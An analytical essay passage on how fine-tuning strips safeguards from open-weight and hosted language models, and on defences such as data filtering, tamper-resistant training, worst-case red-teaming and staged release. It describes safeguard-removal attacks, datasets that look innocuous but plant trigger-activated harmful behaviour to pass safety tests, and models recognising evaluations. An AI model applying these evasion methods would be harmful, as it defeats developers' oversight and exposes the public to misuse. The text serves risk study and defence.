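Evolution has one advantage over the developer of an open-weight model, which is that its old versions eventually disappear. It can't update a living body, but almost everyone alive today will be dead in a little over a century, and their gene variants will survive only to the extent that they passed them on. If a variant that weakens the craving for sugar spreads, the people with the stronger craving don't remain in the population indefinitely, though the correction is very slow.

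Willing deployers also gradually retire old weights as they replace servers, drop products and move to better models. They do this far faster than human generations pass, so the developer of an open model is much better placed than evolution was to get a fix to these deployers, even without any power to force an update.

The comparison reverses for a hostile user, whose copy of a file doesn't age and can be moved to a new disk without loss. They can bring back a version that everyone else abandoned years ago in an afternoon, whereas no one can bring back a population of Neolithic farmers with their original appetites. A model could still disappear if every holder deleted it or lost it to disk failure. That may well happen to obscure models, but it is unlikely for one with tens of millions of downloads, because attackers need only one person who kept a copy and will share it.

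## Judging what fine-tuning by users does to safeguards

Users can change the copies of a model that remain in circulation. Most people who fine-tune a model want something ordinary, such as a model that writes in their company's style or sorts invoices. But fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's safeguards, sometimes without the user noticing.

### Why refusals are easier to undo than knowledge

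A language model acquires most of its knowledge from a vast amount of text in the first and longest stage of training. The developer then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it how to behave, including when to refuse. This second stage generally leaves the knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may still have the explanation in its weights.

Fine-tuning that stops a model refusing only has to change its choice between refusing and answering, both of which it can already do. The examples would have to contain the chemistry itself if the aim were to teach the model chemistry that it doesn't know.

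A 2023 experiment fits this account. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20. The model then became more willing to help with a broad range of harmful requests, including bomb-making and malware, although the researchers had never trained it on those tasks. In a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), they concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the guardrails and revealed bad behavior the model already had, rather than adding new bad behavior.

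A toy model shows how so little training can do so much. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*m*)),

where *m* is a score that all harmful requests share. At *m* = 5, the model refuses 99.3% of them. If fine-tuning lowers *m* by 8, it refuses only 4.7%. Real models are messier, but one shared change can open many forbidden subjects at once, while the knowledge of each subject stays where it was.

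The comparison with evolution fits fine-tuning less well. A jailbreak exploits a model's existing rule for refusing, much as a supernormal stimulus exploits an existing drive, whereas fine-tuning changes the rule itself. The closest human equivalent would be a drug that changed what people crave.

This difference weakens the observe-and-patch reply. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by training the model on a rule that fits the developer's intentions more closely, but even a model that refused exactly the requests it should would stop doing so if someone fine-tuned it to comply. The developer would also have to make the rule hard to change, and any training meant to achieve that has to happen before release.

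### Damage nobody intended

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless, widely used datasets, and this too weakened the safeguards to some extent. Stanford HAI warns that customers may therefore damage a model's safety just by using a fine-tuning service as intended. One plausible reason is that ordinary business examples train the model to answer and never to refuse.

In the toy model, a drop of 3 in *m* would cut the refusal rate from 99.3% to 88%. The model would then answer about 12% of harmful requests, up from 0.7%. A casual check might find nothing wrong, because the model would still refuse most harmful requests.

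The clinic from earlier examples could easily miss this. If it fine-tuned a model on its appointment letters, it would check whether the new letters were good but have little reason to ask the model for malware.

Later work found the same loss of safety and another difficulty in measuring it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, made using two datasets. Safety scores varied with details that ought not to matter much, such as the random seed used in training, which makes it hard to tell whether a proposed remedy has worked.

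Chance alone can produce some of this inconsistency. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 4% of harmful requests, and a test passes any model that answers no more than two out of 50. The model would pass about 68% of the time. A longer test would give more consistent results, but a deployer would still have to repeat it after each round of fine-tuning.

A deployer that knows fine-tuning has accidentally damaged a model's safeguards can usually address the damage, because it wants the safeguards back. It can return to the original weights, or fine-tune again with examples of safe behavior mixed into the training data. The main difficulty is noticing the damage.

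### Safeguards removed on purpose

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, reported that people can easily remove safeguards on purpose. The newspaper removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the report. Altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The maker of one removal tool said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

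Some of these tools edit the weights directly instead of training the model on examples, but the outcome is much the same. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding by the UK's AISI that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can remove safeguards in minutes.

The toolmaker also said that people had used his software to create more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, and the total is about a third of the downloads of gpt-oss-120b alone. Altered models are therefore a small but not obscure part of the open-weight ecosystem.

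The American broadcaster NPR found similar growth. Its report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered by one common method, compared with about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior data scientist, but that now anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it.

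These figures show how many altered models are available, not how much harm they do. The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. For example, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. The Financial Times test showed that the models would respond, but not that their answers were accurate or would help an attacker. Altered models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks for police.

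Even so, removing the safeguards makes misuse easier. A long cyberattack that uses a hosted model may need many new jailbreaks. An attacker with an altered copy has to remove the safeguards only once, or not at all if someone else has already done it, and nobody is watching for failures.

Alice had not notified Meta or Google before sharing its findings with the newspaper. This probably made little difference, because neither company could change the copies people had already downloaded. If the flaw had been in a hosted model, the lack of notice could have delayed a repair by days. Google called the removal of safeguards "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to its safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company also pointed to its pre-release assessments.

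### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Hosted fine-tuning falls between an ordinary hosted model and a downloaded one. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer uses the custom version over the internet without receiving the weights. The developer can therefore check the training data, test the finished model, monitor its use and withdraw it if necessary.

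In early 2025 Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, described two checks it made before a customer could use a custom model. The service screened the training data and stopped the job if it found content above a set level of harm. It then tested the trained model for harmful responses. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test with 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

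A determined attacker may get past both kinds of check. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a harmful dataset can look completely innocuous. The resulting model can also behave well in tests and become dangerous only in response to a trigger the attacker knows. Monitoring the model in use is harder to avoid, because harmful answers must still pass through the developer's servers.

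The checks also hinder legitimate customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected a clean training file as unsafe. Another customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model had failed the safety test after training on data and settings that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and that new jobs should work. Forum posts can't show how common such errors are, but the second case shows that a host can correct a faulty check for all its customers at once.

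In February 2025 the research organization FAR.AI showed that these defenses could fail badly. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models each company let customers fine-tune, as well as an open-weight model from DeepSeek. They scored each model's harmfulness by whether it complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. The highest score before fine-tuning was 6%, as the models refused almost every harmful request, but all four scored over 80% afterwards.

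One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, even though its answers had become much worse and it had stopped reasoning before it replied. The researchers therefore read samples from the DeepSeek version behind their main result and confirmed that it typically gave detailed answers.

At that time, fine-tuning made the closed models about as compliant as the open one. But Murphy and colleagues pointed out that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the closed models. The companies could have added such a filter without changing the weights, and customers could not have removed it by fine-tuning. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filter out. The researchers added that no known method could guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks on either kind of model.

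### Carrying a fix over to custom versions

Repairing the weights is more work when customers have their own versions. According to Google Cloud, supervised fine-tuning of Gemini trains additional parameters, which the service combines with the original model. If the original weights are *W* and one customer's additions are *A*, the custom version uses *W* + *A*. Suppose Google then closes an exploit by changing the original weights to *W* + *R*. It could try running *W* + *R* + *A*, but *A* was trained with *W*, so only a test can show whether the repair still works with *A* and whether the model still does the customer's task.

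A developer with 1,000 custom versions would need to run 1,000 such tests or ask each customer to fine-tune again. But a filter on the answers can cover every custom version at once, as can withdrawing the original model and everything built on it.

### Who still offers hosted fine-tuning

By late 2026, the leading developers had taken different approaches to fine-tuning by users. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* page records that it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and that active existing customers will be unable to start new training from January 6, 2027. Custom models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. The notice gives no safety reason. Supervised fine-tuning was already available only for the GPT-4.1 family, which is well behind OpenAI's current models.

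Customers can still fine-tune some newer OpenAI models through Microsoft. In May 2026 Microsoft made GPT-5 available only to approved customers for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. Checking customers in advance gives Microsoft some protection that doesn't depend on spotting a bad dataset.

Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google's overview of tuning describes no safety test comparable to OpenAI's 13-category one, though the company monitors Gemini for abuse. Since November 11, businesses that resell access to Gemini have been able to attach an anonymous label to each end user, so Google can trace a violation to one person without penalizing the whole business.

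Anthropic opened Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning in 2024 through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists no other Claude model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS stopped new fine-tuning of Haiku on March 10, 2026, and six months later removed the model from the only region where customers had been able to fine-tune it.

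### Whether fine-tuning access is the real weakness

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, argues that restricting open weights misses the more fundamental problem. Critics of open release say that it lets people fine-tune safeguards away. The paper concludes that this risk extends to any model that customers can fine-tune, including most commercial ones, so restricting only the distribution of weights leaves it in place. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned away the safeguards of both the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2.

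The paper also identifies a gap in regulation. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes too little computing power to meet that threshold, even if the resulting model is dangerous.

Keeping a model's weights private isn't enough to protect its safeguards. FAR.AI's results support this, since customers of three companies that kept their weights private could still use fine-tuning to remove the refusals. But the claim that most commercial models allow fine-tuning has become less accurate as OpenAI and Anthropic have cut back on offering it.

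The larger problem is that the argument focuses on whether someone can remove the safeguards and too little on who can end access afterwards. The two models in the 2023 experiment differ in this respect. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so a customer who had stripped the safeguards from a custom version would lose it then. Meta can't do the same to Llama 2, because anyone who kept the weights can keep running and altering them.

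A company that hosts an open-weight model can't stop people from fine-tuning it elsewhere. AWS ended new fine-tuning of Llama 3.3, the model in the Financial Times test, on Bedrock on September 30, 2026, and plans to remove the model from the service in March 2027. People who have downloaded Llama 3.3 can still fine-tune it on their own hardware.

Ending access can't undo help already given, but it can stop further misuse even if every earlier check has failed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* comes close to accepting this distinction at one point, when it attributes part of the danger to people's ability to alter and run models outside verifiable oversight.

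The paper's solution is computer chips with built-in controls that could record training runs and limit unverified ones. This might help with very large models. But if a $400 laptop is enough to strip the safeguards from a small one, the controls would have to cover ordinary computers, including the many already in use without them.

### Fine-tuning as a repair

The access that lets an attacker remove a safeguard also lets a deployer add one. Suppose the clinic discovers that hidden text in an email can make its model forward patient records. The clinic can respond without waiting for the developer. It can collect similar emails, pair each with one response that ignores the hidden instruction and one that obeys it, and train the model to prefer the first. Microsoft describes this kind of preference training as a way for customers to fit a hosted model to their own safety requirements, and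 someone who holds the weights can do it without anyone's permission.

The clinic may not need much data. OpenAI tells customers that it sees improvements from fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, though the right number varies greatly with the task. But the clinic's job is harder than that of someone stripping safeguards, who only has to make the model more willing to comply. The clinic has to stop a family of attacks while keeping the model useful for sorting email.

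Google gives similar warnings to people who run its open Gemma models. It suggests that most of them start from a version already trained to follow instructions, to inherit its basic safety training. It also cautions that too much tuning can make a model lose other important abilities, and that behavior that is safe in one application may be unsafe in another.

The clinic should therefore keep some of the malicious emails out of the training data and use them to test whether the repair works on attacks the model was not trained on. It should also retest whether the model refuses harmful requests, because training on email could have weakened those refusals by accident.

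## Fixing what can be fixed before release

The clinic can repair its own copy of a model, but a developer can count only on the repairs it makes before anyone downloads the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says that actions taken before an open release matter more because nobody can recall the model afterward. The developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, run its own attacks on the model to learn what strangers could get from it, and host it for a while before publishing the weights.

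### Filtering the training data

Someone who removes the refusals from an ordinary model can get the harmful information it learned in training. If the model never learned how to make a virus spread more easily, removing its refusals makes it comply with requests for that information, but it can't provide it.

To produce such a model, the developer deletes documents on the subject before training begins. Training data can include hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the developer has to use software to filter them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*. A program first searches each document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training data.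 A small classifier then checks the others and rejects those that look dangerous. Because it checks so few documents, the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training did.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter deleted every document the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% of the documents there.

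O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The format was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore also scored each answer separately, with the alternatives hidden, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Legitimate virologists would presumably notice a loss in their own field, because the filter removes text that could help with a vaccine as well as a weapon.

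They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of risky biology in 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, so a deployer like the clinic would be unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

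Ten thousand steps offer limited protection because they take little time or money to run. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the likely cost at about $200. The post adds that nobody has rigorously studied how tamper resistance changes as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the main obstacle is getting the documents. The collection they used for the attack, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and really dangerous material would be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering defends well against a lone amateur but poorly against a state laboratory that already has the documents.

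### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well because they could still use facts that filtering had kept them from learning. Someone could exploit this by connecting the model to a search tool. Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, and it stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

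A person who can find the right abstract doesn't need the model to answer the test questions, which the researchers designed to be trivial for a nonexpert who has the abstract. That person may still need the model for a task that requires combining twenty papers and working out why an experiment failed. The study doesn't show how much a filtered model would help with that.

Filtering also works better against some harms than others. Models trained without toxic text have not proved consistently harder to make toxic, and some studies found them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. A recipe for a poison is precise knowledge, while writing a persuasive scam message is closer to a general tendency, because a model could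 learn it from ordinary sales material.

Removing only part of the training data on a subject may achieve very little. For its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and also cut several other biology-related datasets roughly in half. The model performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. That would be expected if a fact that had appeared in forty documents still appeared in twenty. The OpenAI researchers saw one benefit in this result, that an attacker might not gain much by training the model on the missing half.

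### Training against tampering

Most earlier attempts at a lasting safeguard left the knowledge in the model and tried to make the refusals hard to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, observes how the attacked copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will behave better. If *θ* stands for the weights, the developer looks for the *θ* that minimizes

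harm(attack(*θ*)) + *λ* × damage(*θ*),

where "harm" measures how dangerous the model is after an attack, "damage" measures what the training has cost its ordinary abilities, and *λ* sets how much weight the developer gives to that cost.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported the first method to withstand the attacks its researchers tried, including hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. This was encouraging because, at the time, fine-tuning on a handful of examples could undo a model's ordinary refusals. But O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it was delicate and took a lot of compute, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

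As the formula shows, the developer can only train against attacks it simulates. If it tests the model with similar attacks, a good score is little evidence that the model will resist different ones. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined several such defenses and warned against relying on them in their current state. They recommended that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined kinds of attack. *Fool's Gold* (2026) takes up a related criticism, that a durability test misleads unless the testers tailor the attack to the defended model, as a real attacker would.

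Luck can also distort the results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defenses, RepNoise and BECON, under the same attack with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run. Lower scores mean less harmful models. RepNoise scored 16, 44 and 37, while BECON scored 27, 25 and 25. A developer who tested only the first seed would have preferred RepNoise, and could have published a model with a harmfulness score nearly three times as high as expected.

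Researchers have also tried to build models that lose their ordinary abilities if someone trains them for harm. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that both kinds of defense still fail against simple, well-known methods.

Few developers seem to have tried these defenses in a real release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3 or xAI's Grok 1. Given the test results, I would not rely on such a safeguard to justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without it. The safeguard might still deter people who give up after the first ready-made tool fails.

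### OpenAI's attack on its own model

If a model's refusals won't last, its developer needs to know what it can do without them. Testing only the released version underestimates this, especially for larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from FAR.AI, compares dangerous abilities with and without safeguards in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap was wider in the larger models.

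OpenAI's gpt-oss study is the most detailed public example of a developer measuring the gap in its own model before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and applied OpenAI's own training methods to a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b.

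The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology, giving it a web browser and a mix of public and internal datasets, and trained another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

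On one written test about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed this ability. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored below it on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model with browsing.

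The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The ordinary model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as poor use of time.

OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological help available from open models, but not substantially. The company released the weights in August 2025 after a delay for extra safety testing, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed, so OpenAI's researchers were right to assume that people would remove the model's refusals.

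### How far to trust a worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues gave hostile training to gpt-oss but not to the other open models, so their comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But they also list ways a real attacker might have done better, such as using more elaborate tools or training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The test also couldn't account for methods nobody had invented yet, and attackers in 2028 will be able to use whatever researchers have learned by then on weights from 2025.

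I think the larger problem is the standard for passing. If each developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the best open model already available, small increases can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose the best open model scores 45 on a test of dangerous skill, and experts agree that 60 would be unacceptable. If each new release may add three points, five companies releasing in turn can raise the score to 60 without any of them failing. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

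Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a model with existing tools but acknowledge that most current evaluations don't do this systematically. Under their proposal, a model that exceeds the best closed models would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while one that only matches them would need standard tests and shared safety guidance. They also warn that advanced models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

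Most developers do far less than this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It argues that existing practice, designed largely for hosted models, misses risks specific to open ones, and it proposes four approaches to testing in proportion to the risk. Most of the families met none of the four, and one met them all.

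Developers with smaller budgets than OpenAI's can also do worst-case testing. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of the Swiss open model Apertus test each release candidate both as it stands and with its refusals removed. They give early access to a security company, a Swiss military research campus and the federal laboratory for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. A safety lead then recommends for or against release. Removing refusals is cheap, but it reveals only the capabilities the model already has, not those an attacker could add by training it.

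The American company Thinking Machines used a similar approach for its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's internal tests, early access for four outside organizations, and versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. The company says that refusals aren't a durable safeguard for open weights, but it based its decision to publish mainly on the comparison with other open models. Its approach therefore has the same weakness as that of the five companies in the example.

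Some proposals would test whether a model's safeguards resist removal. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* recommends such a test before any open release. The test could help compare defenses, but most current models would predictably fail it. It is more useful to measure how much dangerous ability remains once the safeguards are gone.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks as a hosted model

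A developer can also delay losing control of a model through a staged release. It first offers the model on its own servers, where it can watch for exploits and fix them, and publishes the weights later. The observe-and-patch reply applies in full until then.

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available through its own products and online interface but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the company had expected. Z.ai planned to use that time to test and strengthen its safety controls and give selected security partners access in controlled environments, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the weights were on Hugging Face from August 28.

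GLM-5.3's abilities justified some caution. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. That was slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 remained well behind both at turning flaws into working attacks, but it scored 54.4% on one test of that skill, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. Tse and colleagues later wrote a framework, partly for Z.ai, under which a model that matches or slightly exceeds the best closed models in one dangerous skill should get at least standardized tests, and arguably an outside audit.

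It is hard to find out what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai described them as time for safety evaluation and hardening, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. But *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model on Hugging Face, lists no findings or changes from that period. It mostly reports benchmark scores, and the hacking scores are the same as those My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported at launch. Either Z.ai didn't repeat these tests on the final weights, or the hardening didn't change the model's hacking ability.

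The second possibility would probably mean that Z.ai added refusals. It had room to, since the previous model had refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But by early October, as described earlier, Hugging Face was hosting altered copies of GLM-5.3 that refused almost nothing.

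The license's security review requirement could outlast the hosted period. Some companies that serve the model must pass a review by Z.ai if their revenue is above a set level. This might improve monitoring by major hosts, who have contracts and reputations to protect, but it will not affect a criminal with a private copy.

### Whether two weeks could be enough

A short hosted period works well for flaws that show up quickly, like the flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI noticed within days. A simple model shows how fast the benefit falls away for slower ones. Suppose a flaw has the same chance of coming to light each day, takes *M* days on average to do so, and then takes *F* days to fix. If the developer hosts the model for *S* days before publishing, the share of such flaws it fixes in time is

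1 − e^(−(*S* − *F*)/*M*),

as long as *S* is greater than *F*. The table assumes that a fix takes seven days.

| Average time for a flaw to come to light | Fixed in time with 14 days of hosting | Fixed in time with 90 days of hosting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 63% | Over 99% |
| 30 days | 21% | 94% |
| 90 days | 7% | 60% |

A seven-day repair time is optimistic, since Anthropic needed about 18 days to produce a new filter for Fable 5. At that pace, a two-week stage would end before the first fix was ready.

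A filter would also have been the wrong kind of fix, because it stays on the developer's servers when the weights are released. Unless the developer also retrains the model, the exploit will work again as soon as the weights are out. Retraining can easily take longer than two weeks, so a developer could successfully block attacks for that long and still publish a model with all the underlying flaws.

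The hosted stage may also lead a developer to underestimate misuse. Z.ai announced roughly when the weights would be available, so someone planning a serious attack had good reason to wait two weeks for a copy that nobody would monitor instead of risking exposure on the hosted version. The attacks that Z.ai could observe would have come disproportionately from impatient or careless people.

Z.ai also wanted to give defenders a head start in repairing software, but two weeks looks much too short for that. The company said that its models, working with security teams, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it launched GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of them, about 2%, and was keeping the others confidential while it notified the projects. Some of the undisclosed flaws may already have had fixes, but volunteers still needed to repair the rest and users needed to install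 the fixes, and anyone with the weights could look for the same flaws.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but that had not yet reached users. The study covered six Firefox releases, so the result does not rest on a single case. Users are protected from flaws of this kind only once the update is on their machines.

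Defenders also get some warning because open models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February. On other tests, it was closer to one from the previous November. That lag gives people with access to the best closed models roughly four to seven months to look for weaknesses before similar skills become freely available. Z.ai's two-week delay added only a little to this. If open models continue to close the gap, though, developers' own delays will make up more of the total warning time.

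The delay was still better than none. It put little burden on Z.ai, gave selected partners some time with the model, and would have let the company stop if the tests had gone badly. But there is no public sign of what result would have made it stop.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines proposed a more gradual route in July 2026, a few weeks before Z.ai's release. A limited group would use the hosted model first, followed by the public under monitoring, and the weights would be opened only later. Along the way, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, which might not include publishing the weights.

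The hosted fine-tuning stage addresses a gap in Z.ai's approach. Ordinary hosted access shows how people attack a model through its input, but much of the danger from open weights comes from people changing the model. Hosted fine-tuning lets the developer see some of those changes before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor this stage, but the argument for the stage doesn't depend on that interest. Even with hosted fine-tuning, the developer's checks can miss a harmful dataset, and a careful attacker can wait for the weights to be released.

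The company admits that it has not settled the hardest questions, such as what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage and what should stop it. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a model advanced because it met a standard or because time passed.

Staged release also depends on the developer keeping the weights secret until it publishes them. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked the weights about a week later.

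Thinking Machines also asks whether developers could avoid creating some dangerous abilities. It suspects that some of these abilities don't appear automatically as models become more intelligent, and it hopes to separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. Biology is promising because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that developers can filter out of the training text. Hacking looks harder. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its gains came entirely from later training, which filtering the base model's training text would not have affected. Some of that later training was deliberate practice at finding vulnerabilities, which Z.ai could have left out. But the later training also improved the model's programming, and the skills needed to repair code can often be used to exploit it.

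### A procedure for deciding whether to publish

The procedure below follows from this evidence and is meant for a developer who has not yet trained the model. Each step includes how to tell if it has failed.

1. Decide which knowledge the model should not have, and filter it out before training. The step has failed if the model does as well on that subject as an unfiltered model of similar general ability, as gpt-oss did in biology after OpenAI halved some of the data.

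2. Set a fixed limit on dangerous ability, as well as a limit on how far the model may exceed existing open models. If the case for release consists only of the statement that similar models are already available, this step has failed.

3. Remove the refusals and train the model for harm, with the skill and budget of the strongest attacker the developer is worried about. Supply it with search tools and relevant documents too. Scores that are still rising when the testing budget runs out mean that nobody has found the worst case. So does an outside team that gets noticeably more from the model than the developer did.

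4. If the case for release relies on a tamper-resistant safeguard, repeat the attacks with several random seeds and let people who didn't design the defense choose new ones. A result that changes with the seed, or holds only against the designers' own attacks, is a failure.

5. Host the model first, include fine-tuning for vetted users, and write down beforehand which findings would delay or cancel publication. A release date that stays fixed whatever the testers find is the clearest warning here. Another is that people are still reporting serious new flaws in the last week as often as in the first.

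6. Put every repair that matters into the weights, turn off the filters, and repeat the worst-case test on the exact file that will go out. If an old exploit works again, the developer had repaired its service and not its model.

7. Ask whether the release would still be acceptable if nobody ever installed an update. If the answer depends on a future patch, the developer should keep hosting the model.

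## Counting the repairs that others can make

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to repair the model, but others can still make repairs. Deployers can fix their own copies, hosts can add filters, researchers can publish flaws and advice, and the people attackers target can strengthen their own systems. These repairs are the best argument optimists have for open models, and the strength of that argument depends on which attackers each repair stops.

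### Deployers and hosts

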